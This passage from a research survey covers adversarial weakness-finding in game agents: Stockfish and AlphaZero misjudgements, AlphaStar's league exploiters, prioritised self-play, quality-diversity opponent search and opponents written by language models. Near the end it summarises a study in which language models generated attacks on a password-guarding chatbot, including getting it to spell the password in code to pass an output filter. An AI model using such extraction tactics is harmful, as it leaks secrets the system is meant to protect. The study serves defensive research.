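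Martin and colleagues reproduced the result, and it persisted on the original positions even when the engine searched 20 half-moves ahead. But when they ran the same search on 21,000 positions from online games, the engine failed one of the symmetry checks only 3.4% of the time, averaged over the tolerances they tried. Almost none of the failures were larger than 0.3 pawns.

One reason Stockfish evaluates a position and its mirror image differently is that mirroring the board changes the order in which it lists the legal moves. The search skips branches that look irrelevant given what it has already examined, so a different order can lead to a different evaluation. Forcing the same order removed over 95% of the differences on random positions at the shallow depth, and about two-thirds on positions from online games. At the greater depth, it completely removed only about 10% of the differences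 on random positions and about 5% on positions from online games, although many of the remaining differences were small.

Martin and colleagues call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because a fix would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That is a good reason for its developers to leave it alone, but at least one of the two evaluations is still wrong, and Fluri and colleagues' argument depends only on that. The explanation also doesn't apply to Leela, which uses a different kind of search.

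### Puzzles composed to fool engines

Chess players have long collected positions that engines misjudge. Many are *fortresses*, in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. An engine may predict a win for the side with more pieces, although the game is a draw.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023) tested a version of AlphaZero with a reduced training budget on two sets of chess puzzles. Even with a million search visits per position, it solved only 12% of the first set, which contains multi-step puzzles, and 4% of the second, which contains fortresses and related positions. The second set includes a well-known puzzle by Roger Penrose in which White can draw by keeping the king on white squares. AlphaZero's network predicted that White would win, and after searching, the program predicted that White would lose.

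The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. After this training, it solved 76% of the first set and 96% of the second. Such a program can therefore learn to solve most of these puzzles. AlphaZero had failed earlier because its training had never included them, much as KataGo's training had rarely included large rings.

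AlphaZero did better on new puzzles when they were similar to the ones it had trained on. It solved 88% of the remaining fortress puzzles after training on part of the set, but after training on one Penrose position, it solved a different one only 12% of the time.

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes positions, generated by reinforcement learning, that often take Stockfish a long search to solve, probably because the boards are crowded and offer many lines to examine. Stockfish is slow on these positions, which is different from confidently misjudging them.

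### Teams whose members fail in different places

Zahavy and colleagues wanted to know whether a varied team would have fewer blind spots than a single program. They trained one network to play as ten different players, with an extra input indicating which one. Nine of the players earned an additional reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate. The tenth, the main player, trained only to win. Together, the ten players played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

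One test used 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had found difficult for engines. With 100 million visits per position, the team solved 15.8% more of these puzzles than the main player did alone, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one member solved it. Counting this way requires already knowing which answer is right. When the program had to choose among its members' answers itself, the gain fell to 9.2%, and it gained nothing on the fortress set.

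Because ten attempts usually solve more puzzles than one, Zahavy and colleagues also let the best player try each puzzle repeatedly with different random choices. On puzzles from the chess site Lichess, the varied team still solved more than this player did with the same number of attempts. In matches against AlphaZero from 74 unbalanced openings, choosing the best team member for each opening gained about 50 Elo points, compared with 30 for the main player alone.

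A clearly weaker player can find good moves that a stronger one misses. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired their human-trained network with much stronger versions of Leela, all playing without search. A manager that could simulate future play chose between the two networks' moves, and it improved on Leela's results by occasionally choosing the weaker network's move.

These results suggest that some misjudgements are specific to a particular player rather than to the position. A varied team could therefore supply reference policies for a search like MADRID's. Its members would be less likely to misjudge the same positions than checkpoints from a single training run, although they would still share one network.

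## Exploiter agents in StarCraft league training

Most of the searches described so far examine an agent that has finished training. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) searched for weaknesses during training. They trained the agents of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, alongside opponents called *exploiters*, which were meant to beat those agents by finding their weaknesses. AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official server, but people still found ways to beat it.

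In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and sees only the parts of the map near their own units, so they can prepare for the wrong kind of attack and find out too late. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, so trial and error alone would almost never discover a complete strategy. AlphaStar's network therefore first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and reinforcement learning started from this network.

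### Why self-play can go in circles

DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* uses rock-paper-scissors to show how self-play can cycle. If an agent mostly plays rock, its next version learns to play paper, the version after that learns scissors, and then rock becomes the best choice again. Each version beats the one before, so training appears to make progress.

StarCraft has many such counter-strategies, and some are easier to improve than others. An agent that gets quick results from one kind of army will practise other kinds less. Its play with the other armies then gets worse, so it uses them even less.

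One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the agent plays all its past versions equally often. But this wastes many games on old versions that the agent already beats almost every time.

### Three roles in the league

AlphaStar's *league* is a growing collection of frozen copies of agents, saved during training. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races.

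| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | When the agent restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all frozen copies (50%), and past main exploiters and copies it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus their older copies while it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Each time a copy joins |
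| League exploiter | All frozen copies | When it beats every copy in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With a 25% chance each time a copy joins |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Like the attackers of KataGo, exploiters don't need to play well against other opponents. Once a copy of an exploiter is added to the league, the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to beat it.

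A copy can join the league when its time limit runs out, even if it has not beaten its targets. The league gained almost 900 copies in 44 days, but some of the exploiters among them may not have found a successful exploit.

### Meeting difficult opponents more often

Vinyals and colleagues replaced the equal mixture of past versions with *prioritised fictitious self-play*. If w(B) is an agent's chance of beating opponent B, it plays B with probability

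f(w(B)) / Σ f(w(C)),

where the sum runs over all possible opponents C. The usual choice is f(w) = (1 − w)<sup>k</sup>, which favours opponents the agent loses to. A larger k makes the preference stronger. TiZero's training used the same rule with k = 2.

A weak agent may learn very little if it always plays the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use f(w) = w(1 − w), which favours opponents of similar strength. The table shows both rules applied to three made-up opponents.

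| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal mixture | (1 − w)² | w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 33.3% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 21.5% | 64.5% |
| 0.05 | 33.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |

The first rule matters most when an exploit is rare. Suppose a league has 100 players, and the main agent beats 99 of them 90% of the time but beats the last, an exploiter, only 5% of the time. Its average win rate is 89%, and removing the weakness completely would raise that by less than one percentage point. If all opponents were equally likely, the agent would meet the exploiter in 1% of its games. Weighting opponents by (1 − w)² gives the exploiter a weight of 0.9025 and the other 99 players a combined weight of 0.99, so the agent meets the exploiter in 48% of its games.

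### Average strength against worst-case strength

Vinyals and colleagues tested the matching rules in smaller experiments with only main agents, one map, and Protoss on both sides. They measured average strength with Elo ratings against a fixed set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

Plain self-play produced a rating of 1,519, but its lowest win rate was only 46%. Fictitious self-play raised the lowest win rate to 69%, but its rating was much lower, at 1,143. An even mix of self-play and prioritised matching did best on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a lowest win rate of 71%. Judged by rating alone, there was little difference between this mix and plain self-play.

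The exploiters were then added to this mix. The last column gives a score for each league as a whole, which is the expected result when two leagues each play their least exploitable mixture of players.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | League's score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters improved both the ratings and the league's score, and the score rose far more steeply. But the score measures a mixture of players that can include the exploiters, whereas people faced a single main agent. It also reflects only the exploits that the rival league contains. The ratings may also be biased towards leagues with exploiters, because the test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run.

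In the full run, main agents usually beat older main agents. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 200 rock-paper-scissors cycles containing only main agents, and about three million containing at least one exploiter. This fits the finding in Go that specialised attackers create cycles that rarely appear among players trained to beat everyone.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust, but exploiters could also fail because their training was too short to find the remaining weaknesses. A stronger test, which Vinyals and colleagues do not report, would be to freeze the final main agent and train new attackers against it for much longer, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

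### How exploiters differ from a search after training

MADRID searches for weaknesses in a fixed target, so everything in its archive applies to the same policy. AlphaStar's main agents keep changing while the exploiters train. An exploiter may beat a version that soon disappears, and the main agent then learns from the defeat. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes self-play, which looks for robust agents, from the search for every way to beat a given opponent.

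The league is a record of past weaknesses. To list the final agent's remaining weaknesses, one would have to play every stored exploiter against it and group the successful ones by how they win.

Exploiters have no direct incentive to differ. Their variety comes mainly from the changing main agents and from resets, which make an exploiter start again instead of refining its last strategy. But exploiters of the same race always reset to the same imitation network, so several can rediscover the same strategy. Training also penalizes agents for choosing actions that are unlikely under the imitation network. This helps them keep exploring human strategies, but probably makes it harder to find attacks as strange as that of the robot blocker, which wins without standing up.

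### What people found

A preliminary version of AlphaStar won all ten games in two matches against professional players in December 2018. An early prototype with a restricted camera later lost a game to Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. After the 2019 version came out, Komincz said in DeepMind's post that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

One weakness of AlphaStar appears in the games that DeepMind released. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that top-ranked players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the *cannon rush*, in which a player builds armed towers near the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was building, so it could miss the danger.

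Vinyals and colleagues measured AlphaStar's progress against 17 separately trained strategies, including a cannon rush. The main agents did better against this set as training continued. But a person can vary where and when they build the cannons, much as new attackers of KataGo found new ways to build a ring.

The final Protoss agent lost only three of its 14 ranked games against Protoss players. But AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, which made it hard for people to practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it is in repeated play, so these games don't show how often a cannon rush would work.

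### Giving exploiters a strategy to try

Teams that rebuilt the league also had trouble with exploiters. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), training exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar did took more than ten days per round on the project's smaller computing budget. With fewer steps, exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened over time. As part of its solution, the project reset exploiters to several imitation networks, each trained on different human games.

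Huang and colleagues likewise found that exploiters in their own version of AlphaStar's league became less effective late in training. Their program, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular order in which to construct buildings and units, chosen from 193 that they extracted from human games. Each exploiter keeps its assigned strategy until its next reset. There are two kinds:

- *Exploitative exploiters* start from the current main agent and practise strategies with which it already wins often. They look for mistakes in the details of combat.
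- *Explorative exploiters* start from the imitation network and practise strategies that the main agent carries out poorly when asked to. They look for unfamiliar plans.

ROA-Star also predicts what the opponent is building and rewards agents for scouting. Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their version of AlphaStar for ten days with equal resources, then tested each main agent against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star won 84.1% of games on average, compared with 70.2% for the AlphaStar version. The gap was larger against its most difficult opponent, where ROA-Star won 44% of games, compared with 1% for the AlphaStar version.

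The exploiters account for part of this gain. In shorter experiments without the prediction and scouting, assigning strategies to the exploiters at random made the main agent more robust than AlphaStar's method did, and ROA-Star's way of choosing them helped further. ROA-Star's exploiters also varied more in what they built, although the training did not directly reward variety. As with AED's requests for particular types of car crash, the variety came from assigning different goals. The exploiters could still miss a strategy that appears in none of the 193 build orders.

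Human players did better with practice. Three professionals each played 20 games against the 50-day version of ROA-Star, on one map with both sides playing Protoss, and could study replays between games. ROA-Star won an opening best-of-five against each of them, but two of them finished level at 10–10, so they must have won at least eight of their last 15 games. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that consistently beat it. The results suggest that 20 games were enough for an expert to find strategies that helped.

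### Using the target's own judgement

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up the search by giving the exploiter information from inside its target. After each move that doesn't end the game, the exploiter receives

r − α · γ · max Q,

where r is the usual reward, max Q is the main agent's own estimate of how well it will do with its best next action, α is a small weight, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A move that worsens the main agent's prospects, by its own estimate, therefore earns more at once. An ordinary exploiter has to wait for the final result.

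Bairamian and colleagues tested this in Ubisoft's sword-fighting game For Honor. In 100 hours, a league with minimax exploiters produced 16 that beat the current main agent in 85% of duels, while a league with ordinary exploiters produced 13. In a separate comparison of main agents from four leagues, the agent trained with minimax exploiters won between 66% and 80% of its duels against each of the others.

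More exploiters did not always produce a better main agent. A league that rewarded exploiters for avoiding hits produced more successful exploiters in its best 24-hour run than the ordinary league did, but its main agent lost 67% of its duels against the ordinary league's main agent. Some of its exploiters may have been near-copies from which the main agent learned little.

Relying on the target's judgement could also cause an exploiter to miss the most interesting weaknesses. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% while the ring trap was forming, so an exploiter rewarded for lowering that estimate would have a reason to avoid such positions. A small α limits this problem because most of the reward still comes from winning. In Connect 4, Bairamian and colleagues found that an exploiter guided only by the opponent's estimates failed to learn, while one that gave them a weight of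 0.01 learned faster than an ordinary exploiter.

### Adding best responses to a mixture

AlphaStar's league is related to a more general method called *policy-space response oracles*, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). This method builds a collection of policies for each side as follows.

1. Start with one policy per side.
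2. Play the two sides' policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each side, that is, a probability for each of its policies.
4. Train a new policy to beat opponents drawn from the other side's mixture, and add it to the collection.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The choice of mixture determines what the method finds. Suppose both sides start with rock in rock-paper-scissors. The first best response is paper. If the next mixture is the equilibrium of the game with only rock and paper, it contains only paper, and the best response is scissors, which completes the collection. An equal mixture of rock and paper would produce paper again, because paper gains 0.5 per game against it and scissors gains nothing. Responding only to the latest policy leads back to the cycle of self-play.

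*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) contrasts league training, in which the main agent tries to beat every agent in the population, with policy-space response oracles, which train against a subset chosen using game theory.

The results table contains no information about missing strategies, which limits its use for choosing opponents. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any rule that chooses the mixture of opponents from this table alone, there are games of any size in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a rule with access to the whole game would need to add only a few. AlphaStar also matches opponents by results within its league, but the proof doesn't cover its exact training method.

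Zhang and colleagues instead train several candidates against different mixtures. For each candidate, they estimate how exploitable the best mixture would be if that candidate were added to the collection, and they add the one with the lowest estimate. Their method came closer to equilibrium with fewer additions than earlier versions did. This doesn't guarantee a robust single agent, because a mixture can be hard to exploit even if each policy in it is easy to exploit.

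### Does a population stop new attackers?

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran the test that is missing for AlphaStar. They trained agents against populations of opponents, froze the agents, and then trained new attackers against them. The opponents in each population shared a network design and goal, differing only in their random starting weights.

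In Laser Tag, two players in a small grid world score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps of training to start beating, on average, agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps. Training the agents with 80 opponents as a defence almost doubled the number of steps attackers needed, but it multiplied the amount of training for the defence by 81.

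Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Attacks on self-play agents had more erratic results, which got worse on average after 20 million steps. Some self-play agents happened to be hard to exploit even though they had trained without a population.

In Simple Push, one player tries to keep another away from a target whose location only the first player knows. The defence worked with two opponents in this game, and using up to 16 brought no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broadly different strategies a game allows, which is a handful in Simple Push and a great many in StarCraft.

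The attack on Simple Push worked only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which players could send each other meaningless signals. An ideal player would ignore these signals, so agents trained against the population may have learned, in part, to ignore the channel. The results are encouraging for simple games but give little reason to assume that a large league makes a StarCraft agent safe from new attackers.

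### Superhuman play without a population

A league may not be necessary for very strong average play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players expand armies across a grid and try to capture the opponent's hidden base. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, playing only against its current self, with no past versions, exploiters or human games.

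The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months on the game's public server and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

The version that played online used network weights averaged over roughly the last thousand training iterations. Straka and colleagues think averaging may preserve ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets, which is also a reason for keeping old versions in a league. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network beat the latest one in direct matches at every checkpoint they compared, by 65 Elo points on average. These matches didn't test whether preserving older skills was the reason.

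Straka and colleagues also cite a study by Rudolph and colleagues of games with hidden information. It found that ordinary reinforcement learning, when carefully tuned, matched or beat policy-space response oracles, including in tests of exploitability. This is evidence that training without a population can produce robust agents, but the games were much smaller than Generals.io.

Straka and colleagues evaluated the Generals.io agent only in matches against people and existing programs, and they do not report training an attacker against the frozen agent. The closest they came to a search for weaknesses was 256 games against one top player, of which the agent lost 26%. A player with that much practice could have learned some of the agent's habits, but KataGo also had an excellent record against people before an attacker trained against it for millions of games. The training code and a fast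 simulator are public, so other researchers could train a similar agent and attack it as KataGo was attacked.

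## Evolving many opponents on both sides of a game

AlphaStar's exploiters differed mainly because their targets kept changing. A search can also aim for variety among opponents directly, as MADRID does for starting positions. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues introduced one such search, GAME, in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025). It collects many different policies for both sides of a two-player game. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), Anne and colleagues changed how GAME chooses opponents and proposed six ways to measure the resulting collections.

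### Why an opponent has no score of its own

MAP-Elites needs a score and a set of features for every solution it stores. MADRID can compute both for a football level because TiZero and the reference policies never change. For a policy in a two-player game, they can be computed only once the policy plays against an opponent.

Suppose a cat catches a mouse within a second. The cat may be good at chasing, or the mouse may have run straight into it. Bad mice are easy to produce at random, so a search that keeps the highest scores will collect cats that met bad mice. Anne and colleagues encountered this problem with simulated soft robots that compete to be nearer the centre of an arena. A robot that barely moves can score well there if its opponent is even slower.

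Behaviour depends on the opponent too. A mouse that dodges at the last moment looks the same as one that never dodges, unless a cat gets close to it.

### How the search alternates between the sides

GAME freezes one side for a while, and each policy on the other side competes for a place only with policies that faced the same opponent. In the 2026 experiments, the search ran as follows, with cats and mice as the example.

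1. Create 50 random mice and freeze them.
2. Give each frozen mouse its own archive of cats, with 20 cells.
3. Pick a mouse at random, take a cat from any of the archives, and mutate the cat by adding random noise to 30% of its network's weights.
4. Play the new cat against the chosen mouse. Store the cat in that mouse's archive if it behaves differently enough from the cats already there, or if it scores higher than the cat in its cell.
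5. After 100,000 matches, select 50 cats from all the archives and freeze them.
6. Swap sides, and search for mice that beat these cats.

The search ran for ten such generations. Because step 3 draws on every archive, a trick that works against one mouse can be tried against the others, which MADRID's separate searches don't allow. When a side's turn comes again, the search starts with that side's previously selected policies, which play the new opponents and go into the new archives.

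### Describing a match by its picture

Searching for different behaviours requires a definition of what counts as different. MADRID uses the ball's position, but most games have no such obvious feature. GAME uses CLIP, an image model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. In the 2026 experiments, each picture shows a whole match, for example the paths of the cat and the mouse.

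A fixed grid can't divide a space with so many dimensions, so each archive spreads out the centres of its cells as new policies arrive. A new policy's behaviour becomes a centre if it is farther from every existing centre than the two closest centres are from each other, and it replaces the more crowded of those two. Suppose behaviour were a single number and the centres were at 1, 2 and 6. The closest pair is 1 apart. A new policy at 4 is 2 away from its nearest centre, so it replaces the centre at 2, which is more crowded than the one at 1. The centres are then at 1, 4 and 6.

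Anne and colleagues compared the image model with two alternatives in a battle game with 160 units on each side. One described a match by the units' positions at four moments, and the other used the units' remaining health and the length of the match. The image model led to more varied battles, but the researchers measured variety in a space derived from that model, which favours it. Its best policies also did better in a tournament, which is fairer evidence. However, pictures can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, a chase that curves left may count as different from its mirror image, even if both exploit the same mistake.

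### Four ways to choose the next opponents

Step 5 determines what the other side has to learn next. The original version of GAME uses *behaviour* selection, which pools all the stored policies, sorts them into 50 groups by their match pictures, and takes the highest scorer from each group. This brings back the original difficulty, because the scores come from matches against different opponents. A cat that met an easy mouse can displace a better cat. The simplest alternative is to select policies at *random*.

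The two newer methods start with a tournament in which every stored policy plays all 50 current frozen opponents. With 1,000 stored policies, this takes 50,000 matches. The table shows made-up results for four mice against three cats, with scores between 0 and 1.

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cats from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Mouse B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1, 2, 3 |
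| Mouse C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Mouse D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3, 2, 1 |

*Ranking* selection groups the mice by the order in the last column, on the assumption that two mice pose different challenges if different cats do well against them. It then takes the mouse with the highest average from each group, which gives A and D.

*Pareto* selection treats each cat as a separate goal. It rejects a mouse if another one does at least as well against every cat and better against at least one. Mouse A matches or beats C against every cat, so C is rejected. Mouse B stays because it does better than A against cat 3. Pareto selection can therefore keep several mice that pose much the same challenge, as long as each is best at something.

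### Six measures of a set of opponents

To compare the four methods, Anne and colleagues ran each one 20 times per game. They then played all 4,000 final policies of one side against all 4,000 of the other. In the table, S is the set of 50 policies from one run, O is the set of all 4,000 opponents, and f(s, o) is the score of policy s against opponent o. The two sides' scores add up to 1, so a score above 0.5 is a win.

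| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Share of opponents that the most successful policy beats | max<sub>s</sub> (share of o with f(s, o) > 0.5) |
| Elo score | Position of the highest-rated policy among all policies on its side, from 0% to 100% | max<sub>s</sub> (Elo rank of s) |
| Robustness | Worst result of the policy whose worst result is best | max<sub>s</sub> min<sub>o</sub> f(s, o) |
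| Coverage | How many of 50 kinds of challenge the set includes, sorted as in ranking selection | (groups with a member of S) / (size of S) |
| Expertise | Result against the hardest opponent when the best policy in the set plays each opponent | min<sub>o</sub> max<sub>s</sub> f(s, o) |
| Adversarial QD score | Fewest opponents needed to beat every policy in the set at least once | min size of C ⊆ O such that each s has an o in C with f(s, o) < 0.5 |

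A made-up set of three policies and four opponents shows how the less familiar ones work.

| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Opponent 4 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Policy C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Best in column | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |

Robustness is the highest number in the last column, 0.4. Expertise is the lowest number in the bottom row, 0.6. So every policy loses to at least one opponent, but a player who knew the opponent in advance could always win by choosing the right one of the three policies.

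The adversarial QD score is the smallest number of opponents that together beat all the policies. If policy A loses only to opponent 3, B loses only to opponents 2 and 4, and C loses only to opponent 1, the score is 3 because no opponent beats more than one policy. If opponent 3 also beat C, opponents 2 and 3 would together beat all three policies, and the score would fall to 2.

Robustness is closely related to exploitability, since both concern a policy's worst opponent. But the 4,000 opponents were not trained against these finished policies, so a policy's true worst-case result can be lower than its robustness figure, though not higher.

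### What the search found in three small games

The first game was Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In cat-and-mouse, the cat is twice as fast as the mouse but can't turn sharply, and it has five seconds to catch the mouse. In pursuers-and-evaders, two pursuers try to catch two equally fast evaders in a walled arena with an obstacle in the middle. Each of the four methods used 1.5 million matches per run. Ranking and Pareto selection used a third of their matches for tournaments, and the other two methods used the same number for extra search.

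The table shows the change from behaviour selection to ranking selection. Each number is the median of 20 runs.

| Side | Win rate | Robustness | Expertise | Adversarial QD score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 53.8% → 59.8% | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 2 → 3 | 54% → 40% |
| Pong, right | 57.5% → 64.1% | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 2 → 3 | 44% → 49% |
| Cat | 42.0% → 56.7% | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 1 → 2 | 48% → 58% |
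| Mouse | 85.2% → 87.4% | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 2 → 3 | 47% → 62% |
| Pursuers | 37.5% → 48.0% | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.49 → 0.58 | 1 → 1.5 | 54% → 52% |
| Evaders | 90.6% → 91.9% | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 3 → 3 | 49% → 55% |

In Pong, every policy loses to at least one opponent without scoring. Three opponents are enough to beat all 50 policies in a typical set from ranking selection, and two are enough for a set from behaviour selection. An expertise of 0.50 means that a set always contains a policy that can at least draw with any given opponent, but none that can beat the hardest one.

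The largest gain was in the cat's expertise, which rose from 0.47 to 0.81. A score below 0.5 means that at least one mouse escaped all 50 cats. At 0.81, each of the 4,000 mice was caught by at least one cat, and the slowest of these catches took about 1.9 seconds. The most successful cat caught only 57% of the mice, so the improvement comes from having several cats that succeed against different mice.

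The pursuers' result is less secure. Their median adversarial QD score over the 20 runs was 1.5. Each run's score is a whole number, so half of the runs scored 1. In those runs, a single evader policy still beat all 50 pursuer policies.

Anne and colleagues conclude that tournament-based selection gives higher quality and diversity, but the evidence for diversity is mixed. Expertise and the adversarial QD score are higher for sets that are both strong and varied, and only coverage measures variety alone. Ranking selection had the highest median coverage for three of the six sides, although Anne and colleagues count four in their text. Random selection did slightly better for both pursuers and evaders, and behaviour selection did much better for the left paddle in Pong. These results are surprising because coverage sorts policies the same way ranking selection does, which should favour ranking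 selection.

Behaviour selection did no better overall than random selection. Pictures of matches against a single opponent are evidently poor predictors of how a policy will do against others.

Part of ranking's advantage could come from how it chooses the final 50 policies rather than from better opponents during the search. To test this, Anne and colleagues used ranking to make the final choice for all four methods. Behaviour and random selection hardly improved, but the cat's expertise under Pareto selection rose from 0.60 to 0.71. The choice of opponents during the search therefore matters, and the gap between the two tournament-based methods is smaller than it first appears.

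### If one side were a single finished agent

GAME searches both sides, whereas a search for weaknesses usually has a fixed target. Anne and colleagues compared the two approaches on Hearthstone, a card game. The one-sided search looked for decks that beat a fixed starting deck, while GAME evolved decks for both players with the same number of evaluations per side. The one-sided search filled 62% to 72% of the possible deck types, compared with 27% to 38% for GAME, partly because GAME had to divide its 1,000 cells among 50 opponents. But the one-sided decks had specialised in beating one opponent, and when the two sets of decks played each other, those from GAME were significantly better in seven of ten comparisons.

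That specialisation is the goal when searching for weaknesses in one agent. With a single target, GAME would have no sides to swap and no opponents to select, so it would become an ordinary MAP-Elites search over opponents. All candidates would face the same policy, so their scores would be comparable.

Most of the six measures would no longer be informative. Expertise would become the highest score any opponent achieves against the target, which is a form of the usual lower bound on exploitability. Coverage and the adversarial QD score need many different policies on the other side. One possible substitute, which neither GAME paper tries, is to check which exploits still work after a repair, as with the ring attacks on KataGo.

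A strong target would also make the search harder. The networks in the 2026 experiments had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and fewer than 1,000 weights each, which is small enough for random noise to improve them. Small random networks would lose every game against KataGo, and if they all lost equally badly, the search would have no better ones to select. Wang and colleagues needed reinforcement learning and a sequence of weaker targets to get past this stage. GAME's results show that a search can find varied opponents in simple games, but they are little evidence that it could do so against a superhuman agent.

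### Opponents written by language models

Another way to avoid the limits of random noise is to have a language model write each opponent's policy as a program. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) tests a method they first presented in a 2024 workshop paper, *Quality-Diversity Self-Play*. The model receives some existing policies and their results, and writes a new one meant to be interestingly different. If the new policy is different enough from those in the archive, it is added. Otherwise, it replaces the most similar one if it performs better.

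Dharna and colleagues tested this on a version of cat-and-mouse. The resulting policies ranged from simple rules for turning away to programs that predict the opponent's position or search ahead. The method had the highest combined score for quality and variety of the four they compared. Its best pursuers equalled or beat the human-written ones, but the differences between the methods' best policies were small enough to be due to chance.

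This archive measures similarity by comparing the text of the programs, which may be a poor guide to how they play. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) found evidence of this in Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model and MAP-Elites produced a program to beat the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 separate runs, the champions performed increasingly alike against human-written programs, while their code stayed just as varied.

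The champions also became better against opponents they had never met. This helps someone who wants one strong program, but a collection of exploits needs variety. Kumar and colleagues got more variety by evolving a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 96.3% of the human programs, while the average specialist did so against only 27.9%. The number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77% when each new program faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest.

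Two other projects use language models to look for strong strategies more than varied ones. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write the best responses in policy-space response oracles. They tested the resulting mixtures in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs. The least exploitable version lost an average of 25 points to its toughest opponent, while the same method with neural networks lost 423. Another version lost 38 points to its toughest opponent but won three times as much on average as the least exploitable one, because it exploited weak opponents more.

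Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs to play three-a-side capture the flag and added each new champion to the pool of opponents. The final programs won 61.7% of games against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 34.2% for the best competing method. In preliminary tests, scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games, so any search that relies on a few matches, as MADRID does, may be unreliable.

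Dharna and colleagues also tried their method on fixed targets, which is closer to a search for weaknesses. The targets were seven versions of a chatbot that guards a password, each with different defences. The final archive included attacks that worked on the first six, but none that worked on the seventh, which combined the defences of four others. For example, an attack that got the chatbot to spell out the password in code got past a filter on its answers, but the request was too obvious to get past a filter on the questions.

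The language model then wrote new defences, and within ten attempts some of them stopped all 18 attacks chosen for the test. Dharna and colleagues did not report searching again for attacks on these repaired versions, the step that exposed further weaknesses in KataGo.

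## Finding flaws in cooperating agents without sabotage

In a zero-sum game, an attacker can only hurt its target by doing well itself. When two agents share a score, the attacker can hurt the target by refusing to work. The score would then collapse with any partner, so the attack reveals nothing about the target.

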